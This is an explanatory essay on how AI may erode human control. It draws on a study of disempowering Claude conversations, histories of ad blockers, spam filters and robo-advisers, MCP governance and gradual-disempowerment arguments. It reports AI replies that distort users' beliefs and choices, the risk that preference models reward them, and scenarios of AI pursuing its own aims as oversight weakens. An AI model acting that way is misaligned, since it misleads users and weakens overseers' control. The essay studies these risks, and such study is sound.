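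A more basic problem is that the researchers could not follow anyone beyond a single conversation. They think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never come back to tell Claude. The figures for potential disempowerment could be too high, because the scale for action distortion largely measures how much a user delegates, and someone who delegates a great deal may still get what she would have chosen. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. To find out whether the son had lost anything, they would need to talk to him, perhaps some months after he sent the message.

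Standard Claude data doesn't go back far enough to show a trend, so the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Users brought more personal subjects to Claude over the period, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The people who gave ratings may have changed too. For example, if better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings to complain, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

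Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Users could only give a bad rating to a distortion they had noticed. The ratings don't prove that users preferred the distortion itself, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

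Companies often train AI using *preference models*, which predict which of several answers people would like best. If these models favoured the answers that users rated highly in such conversations, training could make AI more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude. They generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from did not much change how often it chose a disempowering one, so on these conversations it neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it. However, the AI grader that judged the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference between them.

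## Earlier technologies that gave people more capability and less control

Chatbots like Claude are too new to show how people's control changes over several decades, but older software that acts for its users has a longer history. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared four kinds: ad blockers, the recommender systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, "robo-advisers" that invest people's savings automatically, and spam filters. They examined what happened to *contestation*, the organised capacity to challenge and change the rules a system works by.

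They found that a technology can serve people better while the same people, or others it affects, become less able to challenge it.

| Technology | What individuals gained | What happened to organised challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Fewer ads and trackers | Grew around open lists; continues on Firefox but has lost much of its force in Chrome |
| Spam filters | Much less spam | Began with open blocklists, then collapsed |
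| Robo-advisers | Cheap, diversified investments | Regulators opened some decisions to challenge, and firms moved their discretion elsewhere |
| Recommender systems | Help with finding things in huge catalogues | Never formed |

Gamba and colleagues looked for the decisions that limit what any such software can do, whichever company builds it. They sorted these decisions into three dimensions:

- *Infrastructural*: what the software runs on, such as browsers and servers, and who may use it.
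- *Epistemic*: how the software gets its knowledge of users and the world, and who can question that knowledge.
- *Teleological*: what the software aims at, including its default settings and fees.

People can disagree about any of these. Gamba and colleagues use *depoliticization*, a term from political theory, to mean turning such a disagreement into a technical matter that people can no longer challenge together. For example, a browser company that limits how many blocking rules an extension may load has partly decided what users may block, though the limit looks like an engineering detail.

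### Lists that anyone could copy

Ad blocking at first gave people both more capability and shared control. Ad blockers, small programs that people add to their browsers, spread from the mid-2000s. Most relied on EasyList, a list of blocking rules that a small group of volunteers maintained. Anyone could read the list, suggest a change or argue about a rule, and anyone who lost the argument could copy the list and run a rival version. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

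The new ability to block ads helped create the shared control, because before that there was no list to argue about. But a few people made most of EasyList's decisions, mistakes could last for weeks or months, and most users probably never suggested a rule. Even so, the right to copy the list limited what its maintainers could do, because unhappy users could take the whole list and leave.

Gamba and colleagues think that organised challenge needs three conditions, and ad blocking met all of them:

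1. *Public observability.* Anyone could see which sites served ads by looking at the web pages themselves.
2. *Independent infrastructure.* Browsers let people run the lists without permission from advertisers.
3. *Governance that sustains contestation.* People had an open way to dispute a rule.

Industry bodies then took over some of the decisions about which ads to block. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began to let "acceptable" ads through by default and charged larger advertisers for this. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google had helped to found, published its own standards. Neither the people who ran the lists nor consumer groups had a formal seat in the Coalition. In 2019 Google, which sells more of the advertising covered by these standards than anyone else, began to enforce them for all users of its Chrome browser.

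### Chrome's new rules for extensions

Google also changed what extensions could do. Under Chrome's old interface, *webRequest*, a blocker could examine each request the browser made and cancel it. Under the new system, Manifest V3, the blocker has to give Chrome rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the old system ended for all users in July 2025. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reported that the version of Chrome due on 30 June 2026 would remove a setting that still kept old extensions running.

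Google said it made the change for security and speed. Security was a serious reason, because malicious extensions had used their broad access to steal people's data. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the change took away people's power to block unwanted tracking, and Gamba and colleagues also say it substantially reduced what blockers could do.

Tests of how well the blockers work are more reassuring. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the old and new versions of four popular blockers on 114 websites. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Two further samples of websites gave similar results. The study used default settings, visited only home pages and measured display ads, so people who write their own rules or mainly want to block video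 ads may have lost more. Most of the developers in *Developers Insight On Manifest v3 Privacy and Security Webextensions* (2025) had concerns, but some had moved their extensions to the new system without losing anything, while others had removed features or declined to update.

So a typical Chrome user may see about as few ads as before, but Google now decides how a blocker may work. Google raised its limit on the number of rules after consulting the makers of ad blockers, so they had some influence. But they had it only because Google chose to listen, much as the disabled woman in Sen's example could go out only because volunteers chose to help her.

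Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had adopted *webRequest* from Chrome in 2015 to make developers' work easier. After Google's change, Mozilla said in *Manifest V3 & Manifest V2 (March 2024 update)* (2024) that Firefox would go on supporting both the old extensions and the old way of blocking requests. The blocker uBlock Origin therefore still works in full on Firefox. This is the best evidence Gamba and colleagues have for their second condition. Both browsers rely on the same lists and volunteers, so the difference in how well the blocker works comes from the browser.

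Firefox has kept the old interface, which also casts doubt on the idea that Google had no alternative, though keeping it may make a browser less secure.

However, Firefox preserves less control than this suggests. Firefox with uBlock Origin accounts for only a single-digit percentage of web browsing. Somebody who switches to Firefox becomes less dependent on Google but has no more influence over Chrome than before. Mozilla also made only a limited commitment to the old extensions, saying it would support them "for the foreseeable future" and expected to give at least 12 months' notice if it changed its mind.

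### Cleaner inboxes and closed meetings

Email originally had no way to check who had sent a message. As spam grew in the 1990s, mail server operators began to share *blocklists* of internet addresses that had sent it. Volunteers maintained the best-known lists, Spamhaus and SpamCop, and any mail server could subscribe. The reasons for listing an address were fairly open, and a listed sender could ask to be removed.

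The lists could be unfair. Some covered whole ranges of addresses, cutting off a region or an internet provider because of a few abusers. Critics called this "digital redlining", but they could see it happening, and they fought it in technical forums and in the courts.

From the mid-2000s, spammers sent email through large networks of hijacked home computers. Email providers responded with machine-learning classifiers trained on mail from many customers. These classifiers worked better than blocklists against large amounts of constantly changing spam, and the providers with the most data had the best ones. By the early 2010s, Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled so much of the world's email that their filtering effectively set the standard for everyone.

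Senders got no explanation from the classifiers when a message failed to arrive. M3AAWG, the industry's main forum for agreeing on good practice, restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings, so a small company that sends email has no access to the discussions where others decide how senders should behave.

Suppose the workshop owner emails a quotation to forty customers and most of the emails land in spam folders. When spam filters relied on blocklists, her mail provider could have found its address on a list and argued for its removal. Now she may know only that hardly anyone replied. But her own inbox has much less spam than it would have had in 2005.

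Gamba and colleagues conclude that individual outcomes improved while the organised capacity to challenge spam filtering collapsed. This seems right, but the two changes mostly affected different people. Email readers got cleaner inboxes, while the loss of influence fell mainly on server administrators and small senders, since few ordinary readers probably ever argued about a blocklist. Readers lost out indirectly, because fewer independent experts can now find out that a provider is blocking mail readers want and do something about it.

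Another explanation for the drop in spam is that providers won an arms race with spammers because they had better classifiers. Gamba and colleagues accept that this accounts for much of the improvement, and say they can't tell from their cases whether cleaner inboxes required the loss of organised challenge. Secrecy also had a practical purpose, because spammers who know the rules can write messages that get round them. But this doesn't justify refusing appeals, since a provider could keep its classifier secret and still let blocked senders appeal to an independent reviewer.

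### Investment advice and the SEC

Robo-advisers gave people with small savings access to diversified, low-cost investments, which they could rarely get before. A customer answers questions about her finances and her attitude to risk, and the software assigns her to a category and invests her money accordingly. But researchers who examined these services between about 2018 and 2020 found that some of the questions made no difference to the category. Two firms could also give the same customer the same risk label but very different investments.

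These companies operate under rules that existed long before they did. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires investment advisers to act in their clients' interests. To change its rules, it must publish a proposal and let anyone comment, and people can challenge the result in court. Gamba and colleagues think this procedure, which the Coalition for Better Ads lacked, lets people keep challenging whose interests an adviser serves.

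In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in software that advisers and brokers use with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the rule was meant to stop firms from using such software to steer investors' behaviour for the firm's benefit and at the investor's expense. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, pressed the SEC to withdraw or substantially revise this and other proposals, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC withdrew the proposed software rule in June 2025.

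The companies had used the same openness that was supposed to protect their customers, and they were better organised than those customers. But the older duty to clients remained in force, and Swan and Appelman (2025) point out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that the SEC can still return to the subject by publishing a new proposal and inviting comments again. The procedure preserved a place where customers and their representatives could argue their case, even though they did not win.

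Firms can also comply with a rule while shifting their discretion to decisions it does not cover. European law required robo-advisers to show how they assessed customers' attitudes to risk. Gamba and colleagues report that the firms then built their commercial choices into the design of the questionnaires and the default investments. The researchers call this *nested re-embedding*.

Recommender systems never gave outsiders this much opportunity to influence them. In about 2011 or 2012, YouTube changed its main aim from getting people to click on videos to getting them to keep watching, and viewers had no part in the decision. YouTube may have made the change because misleading titles attract clicks, because longer viewing means more advertising, or both.

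Gamba and colleagues argue that viewers never had a choice between different ways of ranking the same videos, because YouTube controlled both the videos and the ranking. This is their answer to the objection that viewers chose YouTube and could have gone elsewhere. That objection is stronger for browsers, since anyone who dislikes Chrome's rules can install Firefox in a few minutes. Few people do, which may mean that most don't care much about who controls their ad blocker, or that they have never heard of the change.

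### What four chosen cases can prove

Spam filtering alone refutes the belief that better results for individuals always come with more control. But four examples can't show how often people get better results without more control. Gamba and colleagues chose histories that had gone in different directions, not a random sample, and nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Europe.

They also derived their three conditions from the same histories the conditions are meant to explain, so it is no surprise that the conditions fit. The third condition, "governance that sustains contestation", is also close to circular because it almost describes the result. The comparison between Firefox and Chrome is better evidence because so much else stayed the same.

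Gamba and colleagues say what would count against their account, for example a technology whose critics kept up an organised challenge without these conditions. The history of work is a good place to look for such a case.

### Machine tools

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. One of his examples was *numerical control*, in which coded instructions guide a machine tool as it cuts metal. Machinists used to work out the cuts themselves from a drawing. With numerical control, a programmer in an office could do this, leaving the machinist to load the metal and watch.

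The historian David Noble pointed out in *Forces of Production* (1984) that engineers had another way to automate the same machines. With *record-playback*, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements so that it could repeat them. Numerical control became the standard instead, and Noble thought this was partly because managers wanted to take control away from workers on the shop floor.

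A rival explanation is that numerical control could make parts that recording could not. A machinist can record only the parts he can make by hand, and the US Air Force, which paid for much of the early work on numerical control, wanted aircraft parts too complicated for that. This gave aircraft factories a good reason to choose numerical control, but it was a weaker reason for the many workshops that made simpler parts.

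Later researchers found that the technology did not determine who controlled the machines. Bryn Jones, in *Destruction or Redistribution of Engineering Skills?* (1982), found that British factories divided the programming between office and shop floor in different ways. Maryellen Kelley's survey of American plants, *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), found many where machine operators wrote programs. Managers often used the technology as Braverman had described, but this was not inevitable.

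In some places workers even gained control. Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1978) describes a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg in Norway, where operators edited the programs that ran their machines. Their new machines were much like those in American factories, but their union could bargain over how the factory used them. Norwegian unions had negotiated agreements that gave workers a right to information about new computer systems and a part in decisions about them.

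This counter-case differs from EasyList because the Norwegian workers did not own the machines and could not take them elsewhere, so they had little of what Gamba and colleagues call independent infrastructure. They had a strong union and enforceable agreements instead. People who use someone else's equipment may therefore be able to mount an organised challenge if they can bargain together.

### Driving for an app

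Driving for an app lets anyone who meets the requirements reach paying customers at almost any hour without a boss or a rota, and many drivers value this highly. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used records of when Uber drivers chose to work to estimate how much this flexibility is worth to them. They found that the drivers' surplus, the difference between what they earned and the least they would have accepted for the same hours, was more than twice what it would have been under less flexible arrangements. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but their result fits what many drivers say about why they do the job.

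Drivers have much less say once they log on. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court noted that Uber set the fares and the terms of the contract, monitored how often drivers accepted trips, and restricted their contact with passengers. Rosenblat and Stark's *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016) found that American drivers often had to accept a trip before they knew where it would go or what it would pay.

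In many cities, the local authority has long set taxi fares, so it would be wrong to compare these drivers with taxi drivers who set their own. But the authority usually publishes one tariff for everybody, and drivers can object to it at a meeting or lobby the politicians responsible. If a platform changes the price from one trip to the next, a driver may not know what to object to.

The court ruled in favour of the British drivers, deciding that they were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. They proved their case from their contracts and from how Uber treated them, without access to Uber's software or an app of their own. This is some evidence that organised challenge doesn't always need public observability and independent infrastructure. But Uber went on setting the fares, and drivers don't have the information they would need to challenge how it calculates them,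 as Gamba and colleagues would expect.

### Who sets the rules for AI agents

Gamba and colleagues think AI agents could follow the same path as spam filters, but in many areas of life at once. Their main concern is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a technical standard for connecting agents to other services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and within a year most of the large AI companies had adopted it. The protocol affects which tools an agent can use and what data it can pass on.

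Making an individual agent loyal to its user does not solve this problem. Suppose the workshop owner asks her loyal agent to compare timber prices. If the company that hosts the agent does not let it connect to a cheaper merchant, the agent will give her the best answer it can and she will still pay too much.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But Gamba and colleagues write that eight large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, make up the governing board, that user groups have no formal standing, and that people harmed by a decision have no procedure for challenging it. They contrast this with the Internet Architecture Board, which tells designers of internet protocols to favour end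 users when interests conflict.

Their claim that membership tier decides what happens to proposed changes gives the board too large a role. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the board decides about money, members and new projects, while the protocol's maintainers keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction. This protects the maintainers from the companies on the board, at least on paper, but it gives the workshop owner no way to appeal the maintainers' decisions.

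The board has also changed since Gamba and colleagues wrote. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation became the Agentic AI Foundation's first philanthropic member and one of its advisers joined the board, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*. The Gates Foundation wants the protocols to suit people in low-income countries, which is not the main purpose of any of the eight companies. But users did not choose the Gates Foundation and can't remove it. It joined at the "gold" level, for which the Agentic AI Foundation lists annual dues of at least $200,000.

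Groups closer to ordinary users have joined with fewer rights. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, became an associate member in May 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation expands to 190 member organizations*. Mozilla had also joined as an associate by October. Associates have no vote or board seat, but they can hear about plans early and argue against them, which is more than M3AAWG offers most email senders.

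Gamba and colleagues recommend giving representatives of users and the public formal standing and a way to challenge decisions on the ground that they harm users. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect records of what agents do, and people to have a real option of running their own agents instead of using hosted ones. The Agentic AI Foundation has not announced such a challenge procedure, but it still has time to create one because the protocol is changing quickly. The foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones.

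A newer trade group for agentic advertising has gone further in dividing up its board seats. Marketing Brew's *Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption* reports that the board has forty seats, with ten each for marketers, publishers, agencies and technology companies. The president said he wanted everyone "involved in the food chain" to have a perspective on the board, but it reserves no seats for the people who will see the ads.

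## Whether gains in capability offset, hide or cause losses of control

Many of the people who will see those ads would choose better ads over a seat on the trade group's board. That would be reasonable, since few people want to spend their time on advertising standards. So an assessor who finds that people have lost some control still has to ask whether what they got in return made up for it.

### The case for accepting the trade

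Most people have little say to lose. In a town of 10,000 voters, each has less than a one in a hundred chance of deciding a vote, and the workshop owner never had any influence over her bank's lending rules. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that countries with free and fair elections can still have great inequalities of power and wealth, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect present democratic institutions to keep AI companies in check. This is a warning about AI, but it also supports the case for trading some control for greater capability. If votes were never going to restrain the companies, people lose less than they think when their votes count for less.

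*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum, goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. Current decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent, so a better one could give everyone more of what they would choose, which is Sen's effective freedom applied to a whole society.

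Few people at a July 2026 workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul shared this optimism. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports that 57 participants voted on 33 statements. They disagreed most with the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents, because people don't know what they want. But the participants had come to discuss how AI could strengthen democracy, so they were not a typical group.

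### Powers that protect other powers

The main argument against the trade is that some powers protect all the others. The owner can write another stock-keeping program if she loses hers, but residents who lose the power to change the council's contracts may have no way to get back what they later lose under those contracts.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By this definition, someone who delegates nearly everything but can still change the aims, the rules and who is in charge is not permanently disempowered.

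A small calculation shows how much the means of recovery can matter. Suppose a company offers to run a town's services for thirty years. If it behaves well, residents' lives will be 1 point better each year. If it behaves badly, they will be 5 points worse. The chance that it behaves well is 80 per cent. If the residents can end the deal after two bad years, its expected value is

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 × 2 = 24 − 2 = 22

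If they can't end it, the value is

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 × 30 = 24 − 30 = −6

The power to leave is worth 28 points here, even though the residents will probably never use it. They hold this power jointly, so it isn't small just because each resident has only one vote in 10,000.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies to worries about disempowerment that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If so, they will keep much of what they need to correct a bad trade. But they could keep these powers formally and still be unable to use them, as often happened to the Polish job-centre staff who had the final say over a profile. The reply depends on whether a vote still changes anything, and the fact that people can vote doesn't establish that.

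### Three rules for combining the results

An assessor who has scored several powers still needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a town is choosing between three arrangements:

- *Managed*: a company takes over the council's finances and gives every resident an excellent AI agent.
- *Mixed*: residents get a weaker agent, and the council keeps its finances.
- *Cooperative*: residents run their own AI system and vote on changes to it, but owe a lot of money to one bank.

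The assessor scores each arrangement from 0 to 10 on what residents can do for themselves, how well protected they are from other people's power over them, and how much say they have in shared decisions.

| Arrangement | Capability | Protection | Say | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Cooperative | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the managed arrangement ranks first. A *minimum level* excludes any arrangement that scores too low on any one power, then picks the remaining one with the highest total. If the minimum is 4, only the mixed arrangement passes. *Recovery priority* ranks arrangements first by whichever power people would need to win back the others. If that power is their say in shared decisions, the cooperative ranks first.

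The weighted sum is very sensitive to the weights. If having a say counts *w* times as much as each of the other powers, the managed arrangement scores highest when *w* is below 1.33, the mixed one when it is between 1.33 and 1.5, and the cooperative when it is above 1.5. Nobody knows how to show that the right weight is 1.6 and not 1.3, which is the same problem as the missing exchange rate between contracts and votes.

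Setting a minimum score prevents a very capable AI agent from making up for a person having no say, but somebody has to choose the minimum. All three arrangements pass at a minimum of 2, with the managed one ranking first, but none passes at 6.

Recovery priority, taken strictly, would require people to give up any amount of food or health for slightly more say. It also assumes too much about what having a say can achieve. The cooperative's residents can vote on everything, but they may not dare to vote against the bank's interests if it can ruin anyone who does. To win back a lost power, people need time, information, some income and protection from retaliation, as well as a vote.

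A sensible compromise is to set minimum levels for the powers people would need to undo the arrangement, and to weigh up everything else. In a case like the thirty-year deal, a weighted sum that properly counted the future would already give those powers a lot of weight, but calculating it would require probabilities that nobody has. Under this approach, the managed arrangement would be hard to defend if the contract were permanent, and much easier to defend if a majority of residents could cancel it at a year's notice and run the finances themselves afterwards.

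### Better results that hide a loss

People can't weigh a loss they haven't noticed. Suppose a council makes 100 decisions a year. In 80 of them, residents and the council's software supplier want the same thing, such as quick road repairs. In the other 20 they disagree, for example about the price of the supplier's contract.

Before it had the software, the council made some mistakes. Residents got what they wanted in 72 of the 80 cases where everyone agreed and in 12 of the 20 disputes, for a total of 84. With the software, the council gets all 80 right, but residents win only 6 disputes, for a total of 86. In a survey, residents might well say they are slightly happier with the council, even though they now win half as many disputes.

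Similarly, email users got cleaner inboxes as organised challenge to spam filtering collapsed, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to some conversations that could have disempowered them. Usage figures are also ambiguous, because people use a tool more when they find it helpful, but also when the alternative is no longer available. Measuring output doesn't help much either, because it shows how much people produced, not whether they could have insisted on something else.

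Satisfaction can also rise because people want less. The philosopher Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this might happen with AI. People would come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on aims of their own, and would say they don't care what happens in twenty years. They would choose AI products that play down what they are losing, and treat anyone who warns them as attacking their status. The writer mostly doubts the scenario, and presents this as its strongest version.

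Such a change is not always a symptom of lost power. The workshop owner may stop caring how her tax return is filled in because she has better things to do. Her case differs from the fox's if being able to do the task easily again would not revive her interest.

Several tests would help to reveal a hidden loss:

- *Count only the disputes.* Record how often people get their way when the operator wants something else.
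- *Track reversals.* Find out how many attempts to change or cancel a system succeed, and how long they take.
- *Give an option back.* Offer a random group of borrowers a human reviewer who can change decisions, and see how many use one.
- *Explain, then ask.* Tell half the people in a survey how the decision about them came about, and compare their satisfaction with that of the other half.

The last two measures can mislead if people have forgotten how to use the option or if the explanation is slanted. The count of disputes is the hardest to dismiss, but it requires finding out what people and operators wanted in each case.

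### How gains can lead to losses

Competition can push institutions into delegating decisions that their customers would rather people made. It might happen to the workshop owner's bank like this:

1. One bank lets AI decide on small loans and cuts the wait from a week to a minute.
2. Borrowers like the quick answer and move to that bank.
3. Other banks do the same to keep their customers.
4. Human reviewers now slow a bank down and add to its costs, so banks that keep them lose business.
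5. Eventually no bank has staff who can explain or change a decision.

Each borrower gained something at the second step, and no bank set out to end human review. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. The pressure to cut back on review could therefore start while people are still formally in charge, because a team whose human members check less will often be faster.

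*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out a limit to this argument. Competition may push an investor to let AI manage her money without checking in with her, but it gives her no reason to let the AI own the money. This is right, but if she never checks what the AI is doing, her control is limited by her ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

A rise in the number of letters can cause losses of control more directly. Suppose the council usually gets 40 letters about business rates, which one officer can read in less than a day at ten minutes each. Then residents start to write with AI models, and 4,000 letters arrive. Reading them would take one officer about 18 weeks, so the council buys software to summarise them. The software now determines which objections the councillors see, and residents learn to write letters that it will pick up.

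Something like this happened at the company whose engineers doubled their output with AI. People there reviewed roughly 30 changes per developer each month, up from 19, but the number they didn't review rose from about 2 to 14.

Software that can process large amounts of material can also help people decide for themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could let citizens and legislators understand government decisions that they would otherwise have no time to study, though it warns of manipulation and of *astroturfing*, or faking a grassroots campaign. In one of the projects presented in Seoul, fifty randomly chosen residents of a city district deliberated on climate policy, while AI sorted other people's submissions and showed which views were widely shared. Another project used AI to interview 81,000 people, and participants warned that the AI had real power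 over the results because it decided what to ask and what to remember.

People may also lose control because institutions stop needing them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage. It brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike, and modern states came to depend on their taxes. In Emerson's terms, citizens have power over the state to the extent that it depends on them. If AI does the work and companies pay the taxes, strikes put less pressure on the state.

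Repression could also require fewer people. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, Etzioni sets out the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that total surveillance used to require vast numbers of human informants, and that AI removes this need. Those informants could also refuse to inform, just as soldiers could refuse to shoot.

These mechanisms differ in how far people's own gains cause their losses. If the residents gave up their AI models, the council would get 40 letters again and could go back to reading them. But the workshop owner's gain and loss have a common cause. If she gave up her AI models, the state would need her labour no more than it does now, because companies would still have theirs.

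### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) brings mechanisms like these together. It argues that economies and governments broadly serve people today, but not automatically. People keep these systems serving them partly by deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. An employer needs workers who are healthy enough to work, and a government's orders fail if its officials won't carry them out. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

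AI that can do most work better or more cheaply than people would weaken both kinds of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would happen if institutions replaced people wherever it was profitable, even if no AI system sought power. They trace the consequences through three systems.

In the economy, people earn less as AI takes over their work, so they have less to spend and production responds less to what they want. AI also takes over decisions about investment and management. In culture, AI produces more of the stories, arguments and companionship that shape what people believe. Harmful ideas have tended to die out with the people they ruined or to make their groups less productive. Such ideas can spread more easily once groups no longer depend on human work. The state relies less on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has less reason to do what they want.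 Its laws may also become so complicated that people can't follow them without AI.

People can use one system to correct another. Voters who dislike what companies do can elect a government that regulates them, and journalists can expose a government that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this safeguard fails if people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and they think losses in one will worsen losses in the others. Companies can spend large profits from AI on lobbying for laws that favour automation, and those laws raise their profits further. Voters are less likely to object if their culture treats reliance on AI as normal. A government that competes with other countries needs the revenue from automated companies, so it hesitates to restrain them.

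At the end of this process, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, where people's share of influence shrinks although their lives may be improving, from *absolute* disempowerment, where they might be unable to secure even food and shelter. The workshop owner's contracts fit the relative stage well, and gains are most likely to hide losses at that stage.

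The paper presents an argument but doesn't measure how far the process has gone. David Duvenaud, a co-author, gave the Seoul workshop his personal estimate that the odds of things going well are about one in five.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they treat society as a passive recipient of technology, although rapid technical change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier workers did.

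Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and China's ruling party keeps tight control over its economy, so neither has to follow the United States. People may also act on what they expect AI to do before it happens. He calls this a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted in time.

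A simple model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence, out of 100, over each of the three systems. Each point lost in one system costs a further *k* points in each of the other two. The total loss *L* in each system is then

*L* = 10 + 2*kL*, so *L* = 10 / (1 − 2*k*)

If *k* is 0.1, people lose 12.5 points, which is little more than the direct effect. If *k* is 0.4, they lose 50. At 0.5 or above, the losses feed on each other until no influence remains. Now add resistance, and suppose that people win back *r* points for each point they lose:

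*L* = 10 / (1 − 2*k* + *r*)

With *k* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.3, the loss falls from 50 points to 20. Jedlička objects that *r* is effectively set to zero in the gradual scenarios.

Jedlička is right that they say too little about resistance, but *r* may change as AI improves. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts from them. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios much less. Resistance that depends on withholding labour is strongest early on, when people may see the least reason for it. Jedlička also relies on *reactance*, the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened, but people don't feel it about a loss that better services have hidden from them. By his own account, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and authorities who suppress a revolt can come out of it stronger.

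He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has warned of one way that could happen, "jobless prosperity", in which mass job losses during an economic boom set off a populist backlash against AI (Gilson, 2026, *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*).

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers will go to people who own capital, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and would be few enough to agree on a way to stop it. Power would therefore become concentrated among some people rather than being lost by all humans.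 The notes put the chance that all humans lose power despite aligned AI at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and describe this as a guess.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power. But the workshop owner could still lose power. According to the notes, the same dynamics are much more convincing as an explanation of how *most* people lose power while a few owners and officials keep it. The notes also suggest that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, since a slow process gives them time to understand it. That depends on people noticing the problems while they can still act.

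### Cheap AI as a tool for citizens

The mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe weaken people's control over institutions, but AI could also strengthen it. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall compares AI with the printing press. Printing made information easier to get, and AI also makes it easier to find and analyse. Voters usually have no time to watch their representatives, who are then free to grandstand or do favours for special interests. An AI agent could follow every council meeting, flag the decisions that affect the workshop owner, and draft her objection before the deadline.

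Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* focuses more on how people organise. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the AI agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) similarly compares citizens' coordinated AI-assisted messaging with a labour union, but acknowledges the worry that such campaigns turn people into mouthpieces.

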